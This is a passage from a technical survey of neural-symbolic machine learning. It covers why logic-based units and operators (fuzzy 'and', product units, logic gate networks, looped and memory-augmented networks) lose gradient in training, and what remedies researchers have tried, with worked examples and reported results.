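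Winner-take-all avoids steep sigmoids, but it gives backpropagation little to work with, because a small change in a unit's position usually does not change which unit wins. FineBlend therefore has its own learning rule, which changes only the winner:

- new answer = η · (desired output) + (1 − η) · (old answer)
- new position = μ · c + (1 − μ) · (old position)

Here η and μ are step sizes between 0 and 1, and c is the centre of the smallest square that contains both the unit and the input. The unit moves towards this centre instead of towards the input because it should sit in the middle of a region where the same atoms are true. FineBlend also adds units where the error is largest and removes those that contribute little.

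*Connectionist Model Generation* (Bader, Hitzler and Hölldobler, 2007) gives the procedure for building such a network from a program. The procedure creates a hidden unit for every subset of the atoms it tracks, or 4 units for two atoms, 65,536 for sixteen and over a billion for thirty. For the even and odd program, a propositional network with sixteen atoms needs only sixteen hidden units, one per rule instance. A trained network can use fewer units than the full construction, but the number of regions it must distinguish still grows exponentially.

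All the experiments used the even and odd program. Each training example paired a random set of atoms with the operator's correct output. In some runs the network started from a wrong program, "Even(s(x)) if not Odd(x)" and "Odd(x) if Even(x)", and training reduced its error. The outcome depended heavily on hand-chosen settings. A lenient rule for removing units lowered the error but let the network grow, while a strict rule shrank the network and raised the error.

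For comparison, the team trained a Supervised Growing Neural Gas, a general-purpose network that also adds units as it learns but does not use the squares. The two performed similarly at first, but then the general-purpose network stopped improving. The team had tested some settings for it but acknowledged that these "might be far from optimal".

In another test, they trained a network on 5,000 examples, removed a random third of its hidden units and continued training. The error rose slightly above the target and soon fell back, while the network grew new units. They also trained a network from scratch, connected its outputs to its inputs and started it from five random points. It settled at the intended model within six steps each time.

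These results show that FineBlend learned the operator and could draw inferences with it. But the test was easy, because the program's two formulas are weighted sums, which two output units with no hidden layer can compute exactly. The team did not compare FineBlend with an ordinary network trained by backpropagation. They left larger and real-world tests to future work and had no method for extracting first-order rules from a trained network.

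Hitzler's later assessments were less favorable. *The Importance of Being Neural-Symbolic* (Hitzler and Kühnberger, 2009) called the first-order systems a conceptual breakthrough but "still severely limited in their scope and applicability", with no straightforward way to improve them. *Neuro-Symbolic Artificial Intelligence*, a 2021 survey Hitzler wrote with Saker, Zhou and others, notes in a footnote that Cantor space can bridge the gap between discrete logic and continuous networks, but that "the approach did not scale". The footnote concerns the encoding in general and gives no reason, but the limited precision and the exponential number of regions are two plausible ones.

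### Codes that the network learns

FineBlend uses a code that its designers fixed in advance, whereas Jordan Pollack's recursive auto-associative memory, or RAAM (1988), learns its code by backpropagation. RAAM is an ordinary network, with for example 20 inputs, 10 hidden units and 20 outputs, trained to reproduce its input. The input consists of two vectors of ten numbers each. Because the signal has to pass through the ten hidden units, their outputs become a compressed code for both vectors.

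To store the nested pair ((a, b), (c, d)), RAAM applies the same compression three times:

1. It compresses a and b into a vector p.
2. It compresses c and d into a vector q.
3. It compresses p and q into a vector r, which stands for the whole structure.

The upper half of the network reverses the process, unpacking r into p and q, then p into a and b, and q into c and d. Since r has no more elements than a, the method can in principle handle structures of any depth. All of the network's units are standard, and reusing one set of weights at every level may let it handle structures that were not in its training data. Training is awkward because the network produces p and q, which are also part of its training data, so that data changes as the weights change.

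RAAM and its successors could not reliably store and recall terms deeper than five levels, according to Bader and colleagues (2004), who cite tests that Kalinke published in 1997. This is probably partly because each unpacking step works on the output of the one before, so errors accumulate.

Capacity is also a limit, because no code of fixed length can represent every tree of every depth. With two kinds of leaf, there are 6 binary trees of depth 1 or less, 38 of depth 2 or less, and about 4 trillion of depth 5 or less. Giving each tree its own code takes 42 bits at depth 5 and about 1,344 bits at depth 10, because the number of bits doubles with every level. A network that has to store only a few selected trees needs far fewer bits, so capacity alone need not have caused the failure at depth five.

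The alternative is to give each part of a term its own units. Bader and colleagues describe a network of this kind that matches terms against each other exactly. The number of units grows with the square of the term's size and the number of connections with the cube, and they saw no obvious way to learn such a network.

### Unlimited and limited precision

With unlimited precision, the depth limit disappears. In the early 1990s Hava Siegelmann and Eduardo Sontag proved that recurrent networks whose weights are fractions are Turing complete, meaning that with enough time they can carry out any computation that a computer with unlimited memory can. Their proof relies on a code much like the one in the Core Method. A single unit holds a whole stack of bits, a store in which the last item to go in is the first to come out. Its value q, written in base 4, has the digit 1 for each stored 0 and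 the digit 3 for each stored 1, with the newest bit first:

- To add a bit b, replace q with q/4 + (2b + 1)/4.
- To read the newest bit, compute 4q − 2 and clip the result to the range from 0 to 1.
- To remove the newest bit b, replace q with 4q − (2b + 1).

A stack with a 1 on top of a 0 has the value 0.31 in base 4, or 0.8125 in decimal. Reading the top gives 4 × 0.8125 − 2 = 1.25, which is clipped to 1. Removing the 1 gives 4 × 0.8125 − 3 = 0.25, the code for a single 0. Two such stacks can replace a Turing machine's tape, and Siegelmann and Sontag built a universal machine this way from 886 units. Every operation is a weighted sum followed by clipping, so the units are simple and similar, and their values stay in a small range.

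The proof depends on keeping every digit. With 24 significant bits, a stack can hold only 12 items, and each removal makes any rounding error four times larger. Gradients also shrink, because each new item placed on top of an earlier one cuts the earlier item's influence on q to a quarter. Bader and colleagues cite Turing completeness as evidence that neural networks can do symbolic computation, but call such results mainly theoretical.

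A network with a fixed number of units and a fixed number of bits per unit has only finitely many states, so it cannot, for example, check whether brackets match at every possible depth. Taken alone, this is a weak objection, because 100 units with 16 bits each already have 2^1600 possible states, and a laptop's memory is also finite. Later proofs keep the precision fixed and get unlimited memory from added units or longer text. Stephen Chung and Siegelmann proved in 2021 that a network of 54 units with bounded precision is Turing complete if it has memory modules that can grow by adding units. Qian Li and Yuyi Wang proved in 2025 that a transformer with a fixed number of weights and bits can simulate any Turing machine if it can look back over a long enough stretch of text. In both proofs the weights are constructed rather than trained.

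Gail Weiss, Yoav Goldberg and Eran Yahav studied in 2018 what recurrent networks can compute with limited precision in a single pass over the input, and compared this with what they learn. The simplest way to track nesting is a counter that adds one at each opening bracket and subtracts one at each closing bracket. A unit without an upper limit can count to 1,000 with about ten bits. Weiss and colleagues showed that LSTMs and recurrent networks of ReLUs can count in this way. Tanh networks and the GRU, a gated network similar to the LSTM, cannot, because their state has to stay between −1 and 1. In training, LSTMs learned to use some of their internal values as counters. The small activation range that makes training easier therefore prevents a network from keeping even this simple record of depth. Counting alone is also not enough to represent nested terms, because father-of(mother-of(john))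 and mother-of(father-of(john)) contain the same symbols the same number of times.

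## Logic and arithmetic units and the loss of gradient

LSTMs learn to use a counter with no upper limit, even though it departs from the standard design in one respect. Units that compute "and", "or" or a product directly depart further from that design, so they are a stricter test of the premise that non-standard units make a network lose its ability to learn. An exact "and", like a threshold unit, gives backpropagation no slope to use, so designers have looked for continuous functions that give the same output as "and" whenever the inputs are 0 or 1.

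### Three versions of "and"

Fuzzy logic, in which a truth value can be any number from 0 to 1, supplies many such functions. "Not a" is usually 1 − a. Three versions of "a and b" are common:

- **Product:** a · b
- **Łukasiewicz:** max(a + b − 1, 0)
- **Gödel:** min(a, b)

The product version multiplies the truth values of all n conditions, so the gradient for each condition is the product of the others. The Łukasiewicz version adds the values, subtracts n − 1 and replaces a negative result with 0, so the gradient is 1 for every condition if the sum exceeds n − 1, and otherwise 0 for every condition. The Gödel version takes the smallest value, so the gradient is 1 for the smallest condition and 0 for the rest.

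| Ten conditions | Product | Łukasiewicz | Gödel |
|---|---|---|---|
| All at 0.5: truth of "and" | 0.001 | 0 | 0.5 |
| All at 0.5: rate for each | 0.002 | 0 | 1 for one, 0 for nine |
| All at 0.95: truth of "and" | 0.60 | 0.5 | 0.95 |
| All at 0.95: rate for each | 0.63 | 1 | 1 for one, 0 for nine |

van Krieken, Acar and van Harmelen (2020), in *Analyzing Differentiable Fuzzy Logic Operators*, studied how such functions behave under gradient descent and found many of them, including some of the best known, highly unsuitable. They proved that the Łukasiewicz version passes back a gradient on only 1/n! of the input space. To see why, call 1 − x the shortfall of a condition with truth value x. The gradient is non-zero only if the shortfalls add up to less than 1. With two conditions, the points that satisfy this fill half of the unit square, and with three they fill a sixth of the cube. With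 five conditions the share is 1/120, and with ten it is about one in 3.6 million. A network that starts with scattered truth values will almost never receive a signal.

The Gödel version always passes a gradient, but only to one input. Even in a nested formula of minimums and maximums, at most one atom has a non-zero derivative, although the forward pass has to compute them all. That atom may also be the wrong one to correct. If the rule is that all ravens are black and someone has thrown red paint over one, that bird has the lowest truth value, so training pushes the network to call it black.

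When ten conditions are each half true, their product passes a gradient of only about 0.002 to each one. A standard unit would pass much less. A KBANN unit for ten conditions, with weights of 4 and a bias of 38, has a total of −18 when all its inputs are 0.5, and it passes back about 0.00000006 to each. Much of the loss therefore comes from the meaning of "and" rather than the choice of unit, because changing one of ten half-true conditions makes almost no difference to whether all ten hold.

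### Rules inside the loss

The best-known use of these operators puts the logic into the loss without changing the network's units. In Logic Tensor Networks, which Luciano Serafini and Artur d'Avila Garcez introduced in 2016, each object is a vector, each relation is a neural network that takes in vectors and outputs a truth value, and a person writes the rules. For the giving rule, the program substitutes every combination of objects in a batch for x, y and z, computes how true "Owns(y, z) if Gives(x, y, z)" is for each, and combines the results into one number. Training adjusts the relation networks to maximize that number.

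This avoids two difficulties of the earlier designs. Adding a person requires only a new vector, not a new unit, and the program that fills the places binds the variables, so no unit has to. But training never changes the rules, which stay outside the weights.

Training on a rule can also make its condition less true instead of its conclusion more true. A common fuzzy version of "c if a" is 1 − a + a · c. Suppose the networks give John's gift a truth value of 0.9 and Josephine's ownership a value of 0.2. The rule's truth value is then only 0.28. Raising the ownership value increases it at a rate of 0.9, and lowering the gift value increases it at a rate of 0.8, so the network can satisfy the rule almost as easily by lowering the gift value as by raising the ownership value. If the gift value is 0.1 instead, the rates are 0.1 and 0.8, and training mostly lowers the gift value. Van Krieken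 and colleagues found this imbalance strong enough to design a new family of implications to reduce it.

On a task with few labelled examples, the largest improvements over ordinary training came from unusual combinations of operators that no longer obeyed the laws of logic. Gradient descent thus worked better with functions that represented logic less accurately.

Rules in the loss can still help. Rinaldi and Serafini (2026), in *sLTN*, list applications of Logic Tensor Networks to image interpretation, recommendation, medicine and computational biology. They write that adding logical knowledge in image interpretation consistently gave better results than training on data alone. Their extension adds ordered positions, such as moments in a video, so rules can require whatever holds in one frame to hold in the next.

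### Rules about time

The weakness of "and" is more serious in rules over sequences, because "always p" is a conjunction with one condition for every moment. If p has a truth value of 0.9 at each of 20 moments, "always p" has a value of 0.12 under the product, 0 under Łukasiewicz and 0.9 under Gödel. The gradient for each moment is about 0.14 under the product and 0 under Łukasiewicz, while under Gödel only one moment receives a gradient, which is 1.

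Andreoni, Buliga and colleagues (2026), in *Time to Reason*, compared the three on a task of this kind. The network is trained on sequences of images, labelled only by whether each sequence obeys a rule, such as "do not package until inspection has been completed". The individual images have no labels, so every correction to the network's image recognition has to pass back through the rule. The choice of fuzzy logic had a significant effect on accuracy. Their system evaluates the rule directly, whereas its main competitors first turn it into a finite-state machine. The system matched the best probabilistic method overall, sometimes beat it, and scaled much better.

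Andreoni and colleagues also showed that only the Gödel version preserves all the classical equivalences between temporal operators. The product and Łukasiewicz versions break some of them, so the operators involved need separate definitions. One reason is that repeating a proposition can change its value. In classical logic "p and p" means p, but the product version gives it 0.25 when p is 0.5. The Gödel version, however, sends its gradient to a single input.

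### Working in logarithms

Taking the logarithm of a product turns it into a sum, which removes most of the product's gradient problem. If a rule has to hold for many objects, one can maximise ln x₁ + ln x₂ + … instead of x₁ · x₂ · …, because both are highest at the same point. The gradient for each condition is then 1/x, whatever the values of the other conditions. Ten conditions at 0.5 each get a gradient of 2, about a thousand times as large as with the product, and a condition at 0.01 gets a gradient of 100.

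Taking the logarithm only at the outermost step leaves the rest of the formula as it was, and some formulas do not fit, such as "everything is P, or everything is Q". Badreddine, Serafini and Spranger (2023), in *logLTN*, therefore carry out the whole calculation in logarithms:

- "And" becomes a sum.
- "Or" becomes a smoothed maximum, which gives every alternative some gradient.
- "For all" becomes a mean, so that a rule about 801 objects does not outweigh a rule about one.
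- "Not" applies only to single atoms, after rewriting the formula to move it there.

They also needed care with rounding. In 32-bit arithmetic, the sigmoid of 20 rounds to exactly 1, so the logarithm of its negation, 1 minus the sigmoid, becomes minus infinity. An equivalent formula gives the right answer, −20.

In experiments that included sorting tumour samples into clusters and learning to read digits from the sums of two-digit numbers, the new version outperformed the earlier ones, and each change proved necessary. But some of the changes made the logic less exact. The smoothed maximum averages over the alternatives, so "true or false" comes out as 0.5 instead of 1 at its gentlest common setting, and as 0.87 at a setting five times sharper. Taking the mean weakens "for all". If one object out of 801 has a truth value of 0.01 and the others have 1, the product is 0.01, but the mean of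 the logarithms corresponds to 0.994. Moving "not" inside the brackets also changes values. With P and Q both at 0.5, "not (P and Q)" is 0.75, while the rewritten "not P or not Q" is 0.5 with an ordinary maximum. Badreddine and colleagues proved that this rewriting never raises the value, so a network that satisfies the rewritten formula satisfies the original at least as well.

Using logarithms restores the gradient almost completely but loosens the meaning of "or" and "for all". That seems worthwhile for teaching a network to recognise things, but it would not be if the network had to hold the rule exactly and draw long chains of conclusions from it.

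### Units that multiply

Richard Durbin and David Rumelhart used the same identity in 1989 for a unit that does arithmetic. Their product unit raises each input to a learned power and multiplies the results:

y = x₁^w₁ · x₂^w₂ · … = exp(w₁ ln x₁ + w₂ ln x₂ + …)

The unit is smooth for positive inputs. A negative number raised to a fractional power is not a real number, so the unit keeps only the real part. This multiplies the result by cos(π · s), where s is the sum of the powers on the negative inputs.

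This unit can express parity, the function that ordinary networks often fail to learn. If the ten inputs are each 1 or −1 and all ten powers are 1, the output is 1 when the number of −1s is even and −1 when it is odd. The cosine makes it hard for training to find those powers. Keeping all ten equal, and averaging the squared error over all 1,024 inputs, gives:

| Value of all ten powers | Mean squared error |
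|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 1.20 |
| 0.8 | 2.77 |
| 0.7 | 1.50 |
| 0.64 | 1.20 |
| 0.5 | 1.50 |

If training starts with the powers at 0.9, they reach 1. If it starts with them at 0.7 or 0.5, they settle near 0.64, where the unit is useless. There is a gradient almost everywhere, but it often leads training to the wrong values. Laurens Leerink and colleagues reported in 1995 that backpropagation had trouble training product units, and they proposed unusual heuristics to help. With those heuristics, the units solved standard problems with fewer neurons than before.

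In 2018 Andrew Trask and colleagues proposed the neural arithmetic logic unit (NALU) for calculations on numbers larger than any in the training data. One part adds, another multiplies by adding logarithms, and a learned gate selects between them. The weights have a form that can easily settle near −1, 0 or 1, so that the unit adds or multiplies whole inputs instead of fractions of them.

The NALU takes the logarithm of |x| + ε, where the small constant ε prevents a logarithm of zero. This loses the sign of the input and makes the output change very steeply near zero. With ε = 0.00001 and a weight of −1, which represents division, an input of 0 gives an output of 100,000 and a slope of about ten billion.

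Andreas Madsen and Alexander Rosenberg Johansen measured the consequences in 2020. Each network received 100 numbers and had to sum two overlapping subsets, then multiply the sums. They ran each experiment with 100 random seeds and counted a run as a success only if it was almost exactly right on numbers outside the training range. The NALU never learned multiplication, but its multiplying part alone learned it in 31% of runs. When the networks had to add the sums instead, the NALU succeeded in 14% of runs.

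Their replacement, the neural multiplication unit, avoids logarithms:

y = (w₁x₁ + 1 − w₁) · (w₂x₂ + 1 − w₂) · …

The weights stay between 0 and 1. At a weight of 1, the unit multiplies by the input, and at 0 it multiplies by 1, so the input has no effect. The unit succeeded in 98% of the multiplication runs, partly because of carefully chosen starting weights and a penalty that pushes the weights towards 0 or 1 later in training.

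On that task, the redesign restored nearly all the lost learning, but its success rate depends on the numbers in the training data. The gradient for a weight is x − 1 times the other factors, so an input x close to 1 produces almost no gradient for its own weight. In 2022 Bhumika Mistry and colleagues found that, for some ranges of training inputs, the unit could not reliably learn to multiply even two numbers. They made it more robust by multiplying the inputs by random noise during training and then cancelling the noise in the output.

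### Hard logic with a borrowed slope

The factors in the multiplication unit can also represent logical conditions. If x is a truth value, the factor wx + 1 − w equals x when w = 1 and equals 1 when w = 0, so the product is an "and" whose learned weights determine which conditions it includes. *Neurosymbolic Framework for Concept-Driven Logical Reasoning in Skeleton-Based Human Action Recognition* (Ilyas, Mehta and Ge, 2026) uses this formula to learn rules such as "arm raised and hand grasping and moving upward" for putting on glasses.

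Their system has 74 concepts and the negation of each, so half of the 148 possible conditions are false whatever the person is doing. If every switch were at 0.1, the product would be 0.9⁷⁴, or about 0.0004, and the gradient would again be tiny. A soft "and" over many possible conditions therefore needs most of its switches close to 0 from the start.

A second drawback of soft truth values is that later layers can use the exact size of a value, such as 0.63 rather than 0.71, to carry information unrelated to the concept. Ilyas and colleagues wanted rules that people could read, so they compute the output with true-or-false concepts and on-or-off switches. These exact operations have zero gradient, so they use the gradient of the soft formula for the backward pass.

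The general method, the straight-through estimator, computes the hard function in the forward pass but uses the slope of a smooth function in the backward pass. In the simplest version, that slope is 1, so the error signal passes through unchanged. Yoshua Bengio and colleagues described the method in 2013 and credited Geoffrey Hinton with the idea.

The method lets the earlier two-weight threshold network learn. With an input of 1 and weights of 0.5 and 1, that network outputs 1 when it should output 0. If the backward pass uses the sigmoid's slope, the calculation is:

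1. The error is 1 − 0 = 1.
2. The output unit's total is 1, where the sigmoid's slope is 0.197.
3. The hidden unit outputs 1, so the rate for w₂ is 1 × 0.197 × 1 = 0.197.
4. A step of size 1 lowers w₂ to 0.803. The output is still 1, so the next step lowers it again.

The first four steps do not change the loss. After the fifth, w₂ is about −0.13, the output switches to 0, and training stops because the error is zero. A step is not guaranteed to lower the loss, because the pretended gradient is not the gradient of anything the network computes, and a large network can drift in a poor direction. In practice the method often works, and Ilyas and colleagues report recognition accuracy competitive with that of systems that give no readable rules.

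### Networks made of logic gates

Logic gate networks are the most thorough attempt so far to train a network made entirely of non-standard units. *Deep Differentiable Logic Gate Networks* (Petersen, Kuehne and colleagues, 2022) introduced a design in which every unit is a gate with two inputs and no weights on its connections. The two units that feed each gate are chosen at random and stay fixed, and training determines only which gate each unit becomes.

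There are 16 candidates, because two binary inputs have four combinations and a gate can output 0 or 1 for each. Each candidate has a continuous version: "and" becomes ab, "or" becomes a + b − ab, and "exclusive or" becomes a + b − 2ab. The unit keeps 16 adjustable scores, z₁ to z₁₆, and turns them into probabilities with the softmax function:

p_i = exp(z_i) / (exp(z₁) + … + exp(z₁₆))

During training, each unit outputs the average of all 16 gates' outputs, weighted by the gates' probabilities, so the signals are real-valued. After training, each unit keeps only its most probable gate, and the network computes exact logic on zeros and ones.

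The finished networks are very fast. On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, a network of 48,000 gates reached 97.69% accuracy and took 625 nanoseconds per image on one processor thread. An ordinary network with 97.92% accuracy took 14 microseconds, about 22 times as long. A network of 384,000 gates reached 98.47%, slightly above the 98.40% of an ordinary network with 22.6 million parameters. Fixing the gates lowered accuracy by less than 0.1 percentage points.

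The results were weaker on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten categories. The largest gate network, with 5.12 million gates, reached 62.14% accuracy, while the best ordinary network without convolution (the reuse of weights across the image) reached 74.3%. Training was slow because each unit evaluates all 16 gates. One network of about five million gates took 90 hours to train on a graphics processor.

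Networks deeper than six layers also trained badly. For any pair of binary inputs, exactly eight of the 16 gates output 1. If all 16 have equal probability, the average is therefore 0.5 whatever the inputs are, and the slope is zero. Random starting scores are close enough to equal that the slope is still small. Petersen, Kuehne and colleagues (2024) found in *Convolutional Differentiable Logic Gate Networks* that each gate reduced the gradient to between 0.1 and 0.2 of its previous size. Even at 0.2 per layer, only about three parts in a hundred billion of the gradient remain after fifteen layers.

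Their remedy was to start every unit with a probability of about 90% on the gate that copies its first input. The slope for that input is then about 0.9, so about a fifth of the gradient remains after fifteen layers. Like the residual connections in ordinary deep networks, this helps the gradient pass through many layers, but it adds nothing to the signal and needs no extra gates.

They also used convolution, applying the same small tree of gates at every position in the image. The best network reached 86.29% on CIFAR-10 with 61 million gates. A smaller version reached 84.99% with the copying start and 76.18% with random starting scores. A network with 80.17% accuracy classified an image in 24 nanoseconds on a reconfigurable chip, compared with 45.6 microseconds for an earlier design of similar accuracy.

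Changing the starting values and adding convolution thus recovered most of the accuracy that the first gate networks had lost. Ordinary convolutional networks are still more accurate, having long exceeded 95% on CIFAR-10, but they use far more computation per image. None of these tests involves relations or variables, so they measure how well gates can learn but not whether gates help a network hold structured knowledge.

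### Fixing the gates

Networks lose more accuracy on harder tasks when their gates become fixed. *Mind the Gap* (Yousefi, Plesner and colleagues, 2025) reports a loss of about three percentage points on CIFAR-10. In the paper's 12-layer network, 49.81% of the units never settled on a gate, and their gate probabilities were about as spread out after training as before.

They used the straight-through estimator together with random noise. In each forward pass, the unit adds noise to its 16 scores and then uses only the highest-scoring gate, as it will after training. The backward pass uses the gradient of the soft average. The noise follows the Gumbel distribution, so each gate is chosen with exactly its assigned probability. Because the chosen gates vary slightly between passes, training favours settings where a small change in the scores does little harm.

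The loss from fixing the gates fell by 98%, and the share of unsettled units fell to zero. The network also reached the plain version's best accuracy 4.5 times sooner. When Yousefi and colleagues tested the two ingredients separately, the noise alone sped up learning and reduced the loss from fixing the gates. Adding the straight-through step slowed learning slightly but reduced that loss further.

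The method depends on a temperature, which controls how sharply the soft average favours the leading gate. At 0.25, the network came within one point of its best accuracy after 440,000 steps. At 1 it needed 918,000 steps, and at 2 its best accuracy was 49.0% instead of 57% to 58%. *Improving Discrete Optimisation Via Decoupled Straight-Through Estimator* (2024) proposes a low temperature for the forward pass, which makes the choice of gate nearly definite, and a high one for the backward pass, which spreads the gradient over many gates. In its experiments on CIFAR-10, this combination gave the most even use of the 16 gate types.

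A unit's confidence in its most probable gate is a poor guide to whether the unit can safely be fixed to that gate. Gerlach (2026) proves this with a construction in *Task-Aware Discretization of Differentiable Logic Gate Networks*. For example, suppose 1,000 units each have a 99% probability on the gate that always outputs 0 and a 1% probability on the gate that always outputs 1, and the network adds up their outputs. During training the sum is 10, which may be the right answer. Once every unit keeps only its most probable gate, the sum is 0.

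In Gerlach's experiments, fixing the gates partway through training worked better than fixing them at the end, because the network could adapt to the fixed gates during the remaining steps. One CIFAR-10 network reached 64.63% accuracy with the gates fixed at the end and 66.41% with all of them fixed after 400,000 of 600,000 steps. A larger version improved from 67.67% to 69.26%. Fixing each gate only when, according to the gradient, this would lower the loss did about as well as fixing them all at once (66.25% and 69.34%).

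Using the gradient to choose a different gate is harder. The most probable gate usually produces almost the same output as the soft average, so the gradient accurately predicts the effect of switching to it. Another gate may look better according to the gradient, but its output tends to be far from the average, where the prediction is unreliable, and switching to it often raised the loss. Gerlach leaves open how to choose such gates reliably.

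## Repeated inference steps and external memory

Most of the networks described so far carry out either one step of inference or a number of steps fixed in advance by their layers. A longer chain of reasoning can require more steps. For example, a program might contain the fact a₀ and the fifty rules "a₁ if a₀", "a₂ if a₁" and so on up to "a₅₀ if a₄₉". If we start from the set {a₀}, each application of the consequence operator adds one atom, so deriving a₅₀ takes fifty applications. A feedforward network with eight hidden layers that uses one for each application gets only as far as a₈.

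A designer can shorten this chain by combining rules in advance. For example, "a₁ if a₀" and "a₂ if a₁" combine into "a₂ if a₀". Each further round doubles the reach, so six rounds cover all fifty steps. The combined rules stay short only because every original rule has a single condition. If each atom needs two others, each of those needs two more, and so on, a combined rule that spans ten steps can have 1,024 conditions. In general, deciding whether an atom follows from a set of propositional rules is as hard as any problem solvable in polynomial time, meaning time bounded by a fixed power of the input's length. Most theorists believe that no network of fixed depth and reasonable size can solve all such problems.

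Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Hierarchical Reasoning Model*, apply this argument to transformers, whose depth is also fixed. They trained an eight-layer transformer on 3.8 million Sudoku puzzles, and it solved 16.9% of hard new puzzles in a single pass. Widening the network did not help, and adding layers improved accuracy but left it far from perfect.

### What a loop forgets

A loop reuses the same weights for every step, so it needs no more weights for fifty steps than for five. If designers know the correct state after each step, they can train a single step and then feed its output back in as input, as the FineBlend team did with the even and odd program. But the examples usually contain only a question and its final answer. The error then has to travel back through every pass, and each pass multiplies it by that pass's gain.

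The loop z ← tanh(2z) shows the difficulty with repeated steps. If z starts at 0.1, it climbs to about 0.958 and stays there, and if it starts at −0.1, it settles at about −0.958. The loop can therefore store one truth value forever, but it loses the difference between starting at 0.1 and starting at 0.5. Near either resting point, each pass shrinks a small difference to about 17% of its size, so after ten passes only about two hundred-millionths of it remains. The gradient shrinks by the same factor, so the contraction that keeps the stored value stable also leaves training with almost no signal about how earlier steps produced it. If each pass instead enlarges small differences, they survive, but rounding errors grow too, and gradients can explode.

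The boundary between the two regimes is hard to predict. *Spectral Margins and Memory Routing in Looped Transformers* (2026) describes a toy loop of eight tanh units. The standard theorem guarantees that the loop settles if a scaling factor on its weights is below 0.117, but it settled at every tested value up to 0.25 and wandered without settling from 0.30 upwards.

What a looped network can compute depends heavily on where the input enters the loop. *Stability and Generalization in Looped Transformers* (Labovich, 2026) analyses loops that receive the input only as their starting state. If such a loop settles, the input's influence on the final state fades exponentially. For almost every setting of the weights, the possible resting points are also isolated from one another, so the network can only choose among answers that its weights fixed beforehand.

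The remedy is to feed the input in again at every pass and to normalise the state after each one. The loop z ← 0.5z + x settles at 2x from any starting state, so its answer still depends on x. The consequence operator also puts the facts back in at every application. Labovich trained small looped transformers on chess, Sudoku and running sums over a row of bits. He trained the running-sum networks on rows of 32 bits and tested them on rows of 512, where loops that received the input only once scored 0% in every configuration.

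### Memory outside the loop

In the 2010s, several groups tried to avoid forgetting by giving the network a separate memory. Alex Graves, Greg Wayne and Ivo Danihelka of DeepMind proposed the best-known design, the Neural Turing Machine, in 2014. A network called the controller reads from and writes to a table of numbers, and every operation on the table has a usable gradient.

To read, the controller produces a list of numbers, the key, and compares it with every row of the table. A softmax turns the similarities into weights that add up to 1, and the read returns the weighted average of the rows. The controller can also shift the weights to neighbouring rows, which lets it step through the table in order. To write, it erases part of each row and adds new content, both in proportion to the row's weight.

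Suppose three rows hold the numbers 4, 8 and 0, and the weights are 0.9, 0.1 and 0. Reading gives 0.9 × 4 + 0.1 × 8 = 4.4 instead of 4. Overwriting with a 6 changes the first row to 5.8 and the second, which should have stayed at 8, to 7.8. Sharper weights reduce these errors but bring back the problem of saturated units, because the slope of a softmax weight w with respect to its own score is w(1 − w), which falls from 0.09 at w = 0.9 to about 0.001 at w = 0.999.

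Neural Turing Machines learned to copy, sort and look up short sequences. One trained to copy up to 20 items could copy 120 with few mistakes, whereas an LSTM failed soon after 20. In 2016 Graves, Wayne and colleagues published a successor in *Nature*, the Differentiable Neural Computer, which also tracked which memory rows were free and the order in which it had filled them. It could store relational facts, such as the connections in a graph. After reading these into memory, it followed a route through the graph with 98.8% accuracy on the hardest training lesson, while the best LSTM reached 37% on the easiest. Because it stored the facts in memory and not in its weights, it did not need retraining for a new graph.

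Results varied greatly between runs: on a set of 20 question-answering tasks, the best Differentiable Neural Computer had an error rate of 3.8%, but the average over 20 random starts was around 17%. Mark Collier and Joeran Beel reported in 2018 that public implementations of the Neural Turing Machine were unstable in training or did not reproduce the published results. Their own version learned about twice as fast when the memory table started with small constant values. The Neural GPU, a related design without a separate memory table, could learn to multiply 100-digit decimal numbers almost perfectly. But Eric Price and colleagues found in 2016 that such a network could compute 2 × 2 correctly and still fail when both numbers had many leading zeros.

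These designs did not become standard. Soft reading and writing access every row of memory at every step, so the computation grows with the size of the memory, and the steps must run in order. The transformer, introduced in 2017, kept the soft lookup by similarity but dropped the erasing and the step-by-step controller, so it could process a whole text in parallel during training. By the end of the 2010s, most researchers had moved to it.

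### The gradient of a fixed point

Other methods let the loop settle and reduce the memory needed to compute the gradient. Ordinary backpropagation stores the state of every pass, so memory use grows with the number of passes. If the loop has reached a fixed point, implicit differentiation needs only the final state.

Take the loop z ← wz + x, which settles at z* = wz* + x. Differentiating both sides with respect to w gives

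dz*/dw = z* + w · dz*/dw, and so dz*/dw = z* / (1 − w)

For many units and weights θ, the same argument gives

dz*/dθ = (I − J)⁻¹ · ∂f/∂θ

Here f is one pass of the loop, J is its Jacobian at the fixed point and I is the identity matrix. Shaojie Bai, Zico Kolter and Vladlen Koltun built deep equilibrium models on this formula in 2019. Inverting the matrix takes a lot of computation, but the inverse equals the sum I + J + J² + …, where each further term carries the error back through one more pass. The one-step gradient keeps only I, so it treats the state before the last pass as a constant, even though that state depends on the weights.

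| w | Fixed point for x = 1 | True slope for w | One-step slope |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 4 | 2 |
| 0.9 | 10 | 100 | 10 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 10,000 | 100 |

With one unit, the shortcut gives a gradient that has the right sign but is too small. With many units, it shrinks the gradient far more in some directions than in others. The error is largest in the directions where the loop retains information longest, and a long chain of inference depends most on the gradient in those directions.

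The formula also assumes that the loop has settled. With w = 0.9, a state that starts at 0 has reached only 3.44 after four passes, far from its settled value of 10. The one-step slope is then 2.71, but the true slope of the four-pass result is 5.23.

### Small recursive models

The Hierarchical Reasoning Model (HRM) of Wang and colleagues uses the one-step gradient. It has 27 million weights in two transformer modules, a fast one that updates twice for every update of a slow one. This cycle runs twice, and the gradient passes only through the last update of each module. The whole procedure repeats for up to 16 rounds on the same puzzle. Each round starts from the state the previous one left and has its own loss and weight update, but no gradient passes between rounds. This method, called deep supervision, shortens the path of the error by giving every round the final answer as its target.

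In *Less is More*, Jolicoeur-Martineau (2025) objected that HRM assumes a fixed point after only four updates, before its state has settled. Her Tiny Recursive Model (TRM) has a single two-layer network with 5 to 7 million weights. It keeps a current answer and a scratch state. In each cycle it updates the scratch state six times and then the answer once, and each round has three cycles. The gradient passes through all seven network calls in the last cycle.

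The usual tests are puzzles in which an answer counts as correct only if every cell is right. Sudoku-Extreme has 1,000 training puzzles, and a good solver program needs an average of 22 guesses per puzzle on the full collection. In Maze-Hard, a system has to find the shortest path through a 30 × 30 maze. In ARC-AGI, it has to infer from two or three examples how to transform a coloured grid. The table gives accuracy in percent.

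| Model | Weights (millions) | Sudoku-Extreme | Maze-Hard | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single-pass transformer | 27 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 21.0 | 0.0 |
| HRM | 27 | 55.0 | 74.5 | 40.3 | 5.0 |
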